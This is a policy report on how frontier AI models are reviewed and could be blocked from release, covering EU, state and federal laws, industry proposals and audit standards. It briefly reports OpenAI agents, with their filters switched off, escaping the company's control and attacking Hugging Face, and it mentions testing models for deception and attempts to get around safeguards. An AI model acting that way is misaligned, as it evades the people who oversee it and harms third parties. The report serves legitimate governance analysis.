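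Under Article 93, the Commission only "requests" measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has tested the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the harsher step of withdrawing a model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

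Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives makers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer soon afterwards and review the measure.

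The developer can then go to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the developer challenges an order to withdraw a model, the courts would mainly check whether the Commission acted lawfully. On complex technical questions, they usually overturn a decision only for an obvious error. The order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

These powers have two large gaps. They mostly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they may never apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research, even though the Code asks signatories to start assessing risk during development. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

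The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but victims can still sue signatories under national law. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require the victim to prove negligence.

By late November 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months, too short a time to show how readily it would order a developer to withdraw a model.

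### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53, the first of the American laws, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

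The framework must describe how the company "approaches" matters including its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. When it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, though it could comply by saying that none were.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law's text does allow this, although few companies would want to publish such a statement. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

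California has one way to challenge the safety judgement itself. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company called a model safe on very weak evidence, the attorney general could argue in court that the statement was unreasonable, though probably only after the model's release. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

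#### How New York's law changed

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have ruled on whether the risk was unreasonable, and not just on whether the company had described its approach.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law and omits the earlier ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with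 California Law*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Before the amendments, Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the RAISE Act the stronger model because it required reasonable safety protocols.

Accounts of the Act from around the time of the first signing are also out of date on enforcement. The final Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives $10 million and $30 million, though it notes that the governor had announced much lower figures. It also names the attorney general as the only enforcer, but the law firm Davis Polk explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce some provisions.

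That office is the main difference from California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can make rules once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Those rules might require more detail about how companies assess their models. The office's power to require an outside review is less clear, because its rules must implement the Act, which only requires companies to disclose how far outsiders took part in those assessments.

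### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later.

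Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the company to write a framework, follow it and publish certain documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, but nothing requires the auditor to test a model. Several reports overstated the auditor's role. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* described "independent inspections of AI systems". The law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman described audits that evaluate "model risks, safety controls, and mitigation measures", which is partly right because the audit covers internal controls.

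The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also examine how the company appoints and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance. This could be one of the more useful parts of the audit, since an auditor might discover, for example, that the officer who is supposed to be able to delay a release has never had the authority to do so.

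Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An unfavorable report has no automatic consequences, but the attorney general can sue a company that broke its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers.

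A good report doesn't protect the company from lawsuits either. The Act leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary injury law, though not under the Act itself.

The audit could come close to reviewing the safety judgement, because the section that the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as California's law does. An auditor who takes this ban seriously would have to ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for calling a model safe. But an auditor could also read the job narrowly and check only that the required documents exist and that the company followed them. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which are still undeveloped for frontier AI.

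From January 2027, Illinois also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so the requirement does not amount to a licence.

### California's voluntary reviewers

California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of state-recognised reviewers called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 regulates companies that audit AI.

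Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations. They must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, so they are better suited than an ordinary auditor to judge whether a safety case is right. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the scheme voluntary.

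SB 813 explicitly does not require these organisations to carry out compliance audits. CIO Dive's report that it sets out how they can assess models for compliance with state law makes it sound like a compliance scheme. The enacted text also doesn't create an AI safety commission. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes one that appeared in earlier drafts, but the enacted text is further down the same page.

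A March 2025 version of the law would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators then weakened this protection, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later draft would only have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. The final law drops the presumption too. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

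The final version is much better for accountability. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the harm from the certifier's mistakes. Now an audit can help a developer show that it was careful, but the report may also help a plaintiff if it contains warnings that the developer ignored.

Legislators also narrowed what an audit would assess. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a version in which an audit could test a model against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft defined an audit as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final law, an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

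#### Rules for the auditors

AB 1405 uses the same definition. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit.

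The rule on auditors moving to the companies they audit is weaker. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after it ends. AI companies pay very well, and an auditor who hopes to work for one has a reason not to annoy it.

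The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it. It must also list any important gaps in the auditor's access, which makes it harder for a company to present a superficial audit as a thorough one. The state can remove a dishonest or incompetent auditor from the register, but AB 1405 gives it no new power over a developer that fails an audit.

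### The five laws compared

| Law | What the outsider checks | Who chooses and pays | What follows from a bad finding | Does passing protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No outside check required; the developer describes any it uses | The developer | Nothing automatic; the state can seek up to $1 million if the developer broke its own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside check required; the developer discloses any involvement | The developer | Nothing automatic; violations of the Act can cost up to $1 million, then $3 million | There is no required review to pass |
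| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed its framework and the Act's other rules on safety documents | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted report; the state can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| California SB 813 | Possibly the safety judgement, if the developer volunteers | The developer | Nothing under this law | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide a lawsuit |
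| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Usually the audited company | The company receives a list of deficiencies | No |

### Checking compliance and checking the judgement

The hypothetical volunteer trial at the start of this report shows how limited a compliance audit is. In that trial, the model multiplied the success rate by 1.75, and the developer's threshold was a doubling. An auditor in Illinois could check that the trial took place, that somebody compared the result with the threshold, and that the right people approved the release, and the developer would have complied if all three were true.

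The auditor wouldn't have to ask whether doubling was a sensible threshold, or whether results from a harmless task were informative about real weapons. The imprecision of the result wouldn't matter either, unless the policy specified how to handle uncertainty. The developer would still make all of these judgements, and could not honestly claim that the auditor had endorsed them.

An audit of this kind can confirm that a company followed a bad policy. Readers who see "independent audit" may assume, as some of the press did, that an expert found the model safe. The law may even reward bad policies, because a company that promises more in its framework gives the auditor and the attorney general more to find fault with.

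Supporters can reply that a policy does little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Both SB 53 and SB 315 let the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, but it first has to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without outside verification, California might enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. An Illinois auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a test or released a model without the required approval. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when another company told it, so developers do not always notice such failures themselves.

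This reply is convincing for companies that already have good policies, and several developers promise quite a lot. It doesn't help much if a company rewrites its policy just before it would have to act. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July, a week before the date on which METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic published and explained the revision, as the state laws require, without judging whether the revision was a good idea.

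The two kinds of review overlap, depending on how a company writes its framework. If the company promises to run five specific tests, the auditor only has to check that it ran them, but if it promises to release a model only with "adequate safeguards", the auditor has to judge what is adequate. Companies that want to avoid outside judgement therefore have a reason to promise procedures rather than results.

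### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Jones Walker notes. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also called for a federal law to override them.

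An executive order can't repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. After Trump signed the order, New York still finished its amendments, and Illinois and California still passed their audit laws. The order may have influenced the states anyway, since a law that requires only disclosure gives the Justice Department less to challenge than one that blocks products.

The state laws also allow for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois would let a company comply with a federal standard in place of the whole Act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. This condition refers to audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which seems broader than the compliance audit Illinois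 requires. The White House Accord of September includes outside auditors but is voluntary, so it probably doesn't meet the condition.

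## Proposals for a reviewer that could block a release

American state laws don't let a reviewer stop a release because a model is unsafe. Within six weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind each published a plan for federal oversight that would go further. The plans differ on whether anyone outside the company should be able to block a release. The AI governance nonprofit Fathom, the think tank Third Way and two members of Congress also back plans for outside review.

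### Anthropic's power to block or reverse

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would have to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish its own view of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

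A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed the required documents or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards

The agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

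Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power. One would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so if the developer and the evaluator both called the risk low, the agency's experts could not block the model even if they strongly disagreed. The evaluator's opinion would matter a great deal, although it could not ban anything itself. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report would not have met the fourth ground, because METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

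Another option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary remedy itself, which would lapse unless the court upheld it. Developers could also challenge the agency's decisions through fast-track court review.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the framework, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and writes, more bluntly than the framework does, that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wanted an agency with this power "from Day 1". That position fits the essay better than the framework, which lists the power among "possible approaches" and lets policymakers start with something lighter. The framework also does not clearly require developers to wait for the evaluator before a release, since the evaluator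 reviews a risk report due every six months. In November Amodei went further and proposed letting regulators block training and internal use.

Anthropic, which currently chooses its own evaluators, wants to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator that will ask the least and judge most generously. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

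Anthropic writes that compliance, including passing the review, should give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this plan. It already publishes risk reports and admits outside reviewers, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost competitors that do neither. Anthropic would also benefit from limits on the agency, since two days after the plan came out, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led the company to withdraw its newest models. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why a company would refuse any legal protection in return for accepting a regulator that could ban its products, or why it would ask for such a regulator at all.

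### A standards body like the one for stockbrokers

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a body funded mostly by industry. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

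The body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would judge the model more than the developer's safety case. For example, it would run the volunteer trial itself and decide what result was too high.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were public. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, how quickly the body would have to answer, whether a developer could appeal, or who would be liable if an approved model did harm.

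Appeals could follow FINRA's model, in which a broker can take a disciplinary decision to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. A private standards body with a veto over AI models would probably face the same objection, so a government agency might have to review its refusals before they took effect.

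The plan quickly found support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division among those who endorsed it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report, published three days after the essay, that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA and developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Google and Microsoft can easily afford the body's fees. They may support the plan because they think it would work, or because they expect to have influence over a body they pay for.

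### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Evaluation would become compulsory once CAISI had enough skilled staff. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, but could still release the model against CAISI's advice.

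If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI wants to protect gradual releases and avoid "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also says developers should remain responsible for their decisions and that the law should give them no blanket safe harbours.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan thinks public disclosure, with liability for severe harm, would work for most of what the plan covers. This approach is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards doesn't undo one. She also points out that OpenAI never says how careful a developer must be to escape liability, or whether following the rules would count in its favour.

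OpenAI has a clear interest in its plan, which would leave every release decision with the developer. The plan would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would disappear before a working replacement existed. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI's plan would still add something useful by making CAISI's evaluations compulsory and their findings public.

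### Private verifiers and safe harbours

Fathom promotes a market of private reviewers called independent verification organisations. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, explains the idea. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk. It also licenses the organisations, which lose their licences if they stop being independent of the industry. The organisations work out how to test for the outcomes, and they certify models whose developers volunteer. A developer that stops meeting the standard loses its certificate.

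In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar scheme called regulatory markets. According to Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a private regulator in their scheme, unlike Fathom's verifiers, could impose serious penalties on a developer.

In Fathom's voluntary scheme, a verifier can refuse a developer the seal of approval, but the developer can still release the model. To make the seal worth having, a state could add a safe harbour that protects certified developers from some lawsuits.

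This protection from lawsuits is most valuable to developers that expect to be sued, and those may well be the ones with dangerous models. Like premarket approval of medical devices, or the immunity that California considered and then dropped, it would leave victims to bear the losses from a mistaken approval. Without it, though, developers have less reason to volunteer for review.

#### The FRONTIER Act

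In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private verifier, which could see their unredacted records at any time. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

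Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier judges whether a developer's precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier, a private company, would therefore both estimate the risk and decide how much of it the public should bear. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each order must give its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary has to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then take the case to the federal courts in Washington.

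The bill also gives verifiers a reason to put objections in writing. A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless it can show that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer ignored it.

Fathom supports the bill. So does King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, who likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. LegiScan's September record, *FRONTIER Act*, lists the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

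#### Third Way's compulsory check

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) identifies a gap in the bill, which doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether the model should go out. He wants Congress to require that decision for every frontier model and bar models that fail from the market. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could make the decision. Any block would have to be temporary and reversible as far as possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

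Sexton says he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, because it already has one in practice. His plan would still create a veto, but with clearer rules than the Commerce Department followed in June. Third Way sells neither AI models nor audits, so it has less direct interest in the outcome than developers do.

| Proposal | Who may say no | Deadline | Appeal | Liability after a yes |
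|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, on listed grounds | None for the agency | Fast-track court review | The developer remains liable |
| Hassabis | The standards body, once passing is compulsory | Review begins up to 30 days before release; none for an answer | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Only the developer | Set by law; release allowed if CAISI misses it | Nothing to appeal | No blanket safe harbour |
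| Fathom's voluntary market | Only the developer; a verifier can refuse a certificate | None | Not specified | Possible protection from lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | 72 hours for the verifier's warning | Hearing, then federal court | Generally applicable state laws still apply |
| Third Way | CAISI or a licensed verifier | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

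### How far an audit can be trusted

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor can see | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from outside, and a few internal documents | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with enough investment |
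| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, and any other area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Not yet |

Audits at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out serious deception by the company.

The scale applies to the company as a whole because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-protected public model and miss a riskier one that staff use internally, or the company might loosen a filter after the audit. In July 2026, an auditor who had tested only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had switched off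 those agents' filters.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They make fairly modest claims about what audits can do today, though, and they recommend that a nonprofit oversee the auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose safe harbours for people who audit or study AI systems in good faith. Unlike Fathom's, these would not protect a developer from legal claims by people its model harms.

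#### What a reviewer needs before it can say no

A reviewer needs less evidence to refuse a model than to approve one if the developer has to prove its case. The imprecise result of the volunteer trial, for example, is a sound reason to refuse until the developer runs a larger one. To approve the model, a reviewer would also have to know that the tested version is the one the public will get and that the developer left nothing out. A level 1 audit may therefore justify a temporary refusal, but it provides little support for an approval.

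A reviewer that refuses a release should identify the claim that failed and the evidence that would support it. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether to run another test or abandon the model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without being able to influence the conclusions. That chance matters more if the reviewer has a veto, because a reviewer who misreads a table could then hold up a harmless model.

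A level 2 audit takes months, so a reviewer that first saw a company's model 30 days before release, as in Hassabis's plan, could manage level 1 at best. It could do better if it already knew the company's staff, records and earlier models. This is a strong argument for the continuing access that the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers and that METR now has at Anthropic.

Nobody has measured how many unsafe models any of these reviewers would catch. Hassabis sensibly would make his tests compulsory only after they had been shown to work, but he doesn't propose a way to show it, such as planting known flaws in safety cases to see whether reviewers find them. A reviewer that missed most of the flaws shouldn't have a veto, though it could still publish its opinions.

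### Objections to private and public gatekeepers

#### The credit-rating problem

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but their mistakes took years to surface, and refusing business would have lost them customers immediately. Scholl expects competing AI verifiers to behave the same way, offering the minimum the government requires as quickly and cheaply as possible. He adds that buyers of AI models may not demand better, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

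The threat of losing a licence does little to deter careless verification if failures are rare. Suppose a careless verifier certifies ten models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that exposes the mistake. The verifier has about a 90% chance of getting through one year without such a disaster, and about a 60% chance of getting through five.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. Anthropic's idea of first rating evaluators partly answers this objection, since they could compete for a good rating from the agency instead of for a developer's business. But the agency would need to recognise good work, and a verifier that depends on its rating might avoid criticising the government.

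Some evidence suggests that assigning auditors works better than letting companies choose them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to polluting factories. A central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported pollution far more truthfully than auditors whom factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited polluted less. Rechecking would be harder in AI, because judging whether a model would help a terrorist is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Such a system may also be hard to adopt. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked the SEC to study one for credit ratings, but the SEC never set it up.

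#### Too few reviewers, and the cost of waiting

Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Khan questions whether one is needed. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many cases to handle themselves, but only about five companies build frontier models. Government staff could assess these companies directly, without taking money from them, and would have easier access to classified information.

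Reviewers would need more money than they have now. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million. Sexton wants it to be at least $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, raises a similar concern about the new office that would license verifiers.

A reviewer with too few staff may miss its deadlines. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer can then release the model anyway, so the review is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If a release requires the reviewer's consent, the model has to wait. Sexton worries about such delays, since the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. In June 2026, the agency approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years.

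Khan suggests giving an overdue review a limited extension. That seems the best of the three options, as long as the reviewer cannot renew the extension indefinitely. If it could, a government could stop releases by not hiring staff for the reviewer. Under OpenAI's rule, a government could end the reviews in the same way. The reported stop-work order at CAISI earlier in 2026 makes both possibilities plausible.

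#### Capture, and the advantage to large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Khan thinks the main danger of capture lies in the tests, because whoever defines the measure of a risk largely decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of automated research together with developers, and Hassabis would have the standards body consult them on its first tests. Developers have much of the expertise, so excluding them would probably produce bad tests. Khan would let them contribute but have the public body publish its methods, have those methods independently checked and keep the final say. Hassabis also wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

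Hiring creates a similar problem. The people best able to evaluate frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, and may want to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and reviewers, and Anthropic suggests them for evaluators who leave to join a developer.

Large companies can also spread the cost of a review over more revenue. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to compete with large companies. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring verifiers only for companies with billions in revenue, but that would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The body Hassabis proposes would cover that model, because its threshold depends on what a model can do, but the small company would have to pass the same tests as Google. Public funding for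 reviews would ease the financial burden on small companies without exempting dangerous models.

#### Political favours

Sexton doubts that officials would have treated a similar weakness in an OpenAI model the way they treated the one in Fable 5. He writes that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. Future presidents could also use a power over releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

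Fathom would separate the facts from the politics by having private experts do the testing. Scholl finds this naive, since the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. The FRONTIER Act doesn't achieve this separation anyway, because the verifier only warns and a member of the president's cabinet decides.

Rules on how the government may block a release are more promising. Anthropic's proposal would hold equally capable models to the same standard and bar the agency from favouring or punishing a company for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to describe the danger differently and use export law, as they did in June, but a judge could ask why they had avoided the procedure Congress wrote.

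These rules protect a company from a hostile government, but they do less to stop a government friendly to the company from ignoring a warning, because both plans allow officials to act without requiring it. A verifier could report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could still leave the model on the market.
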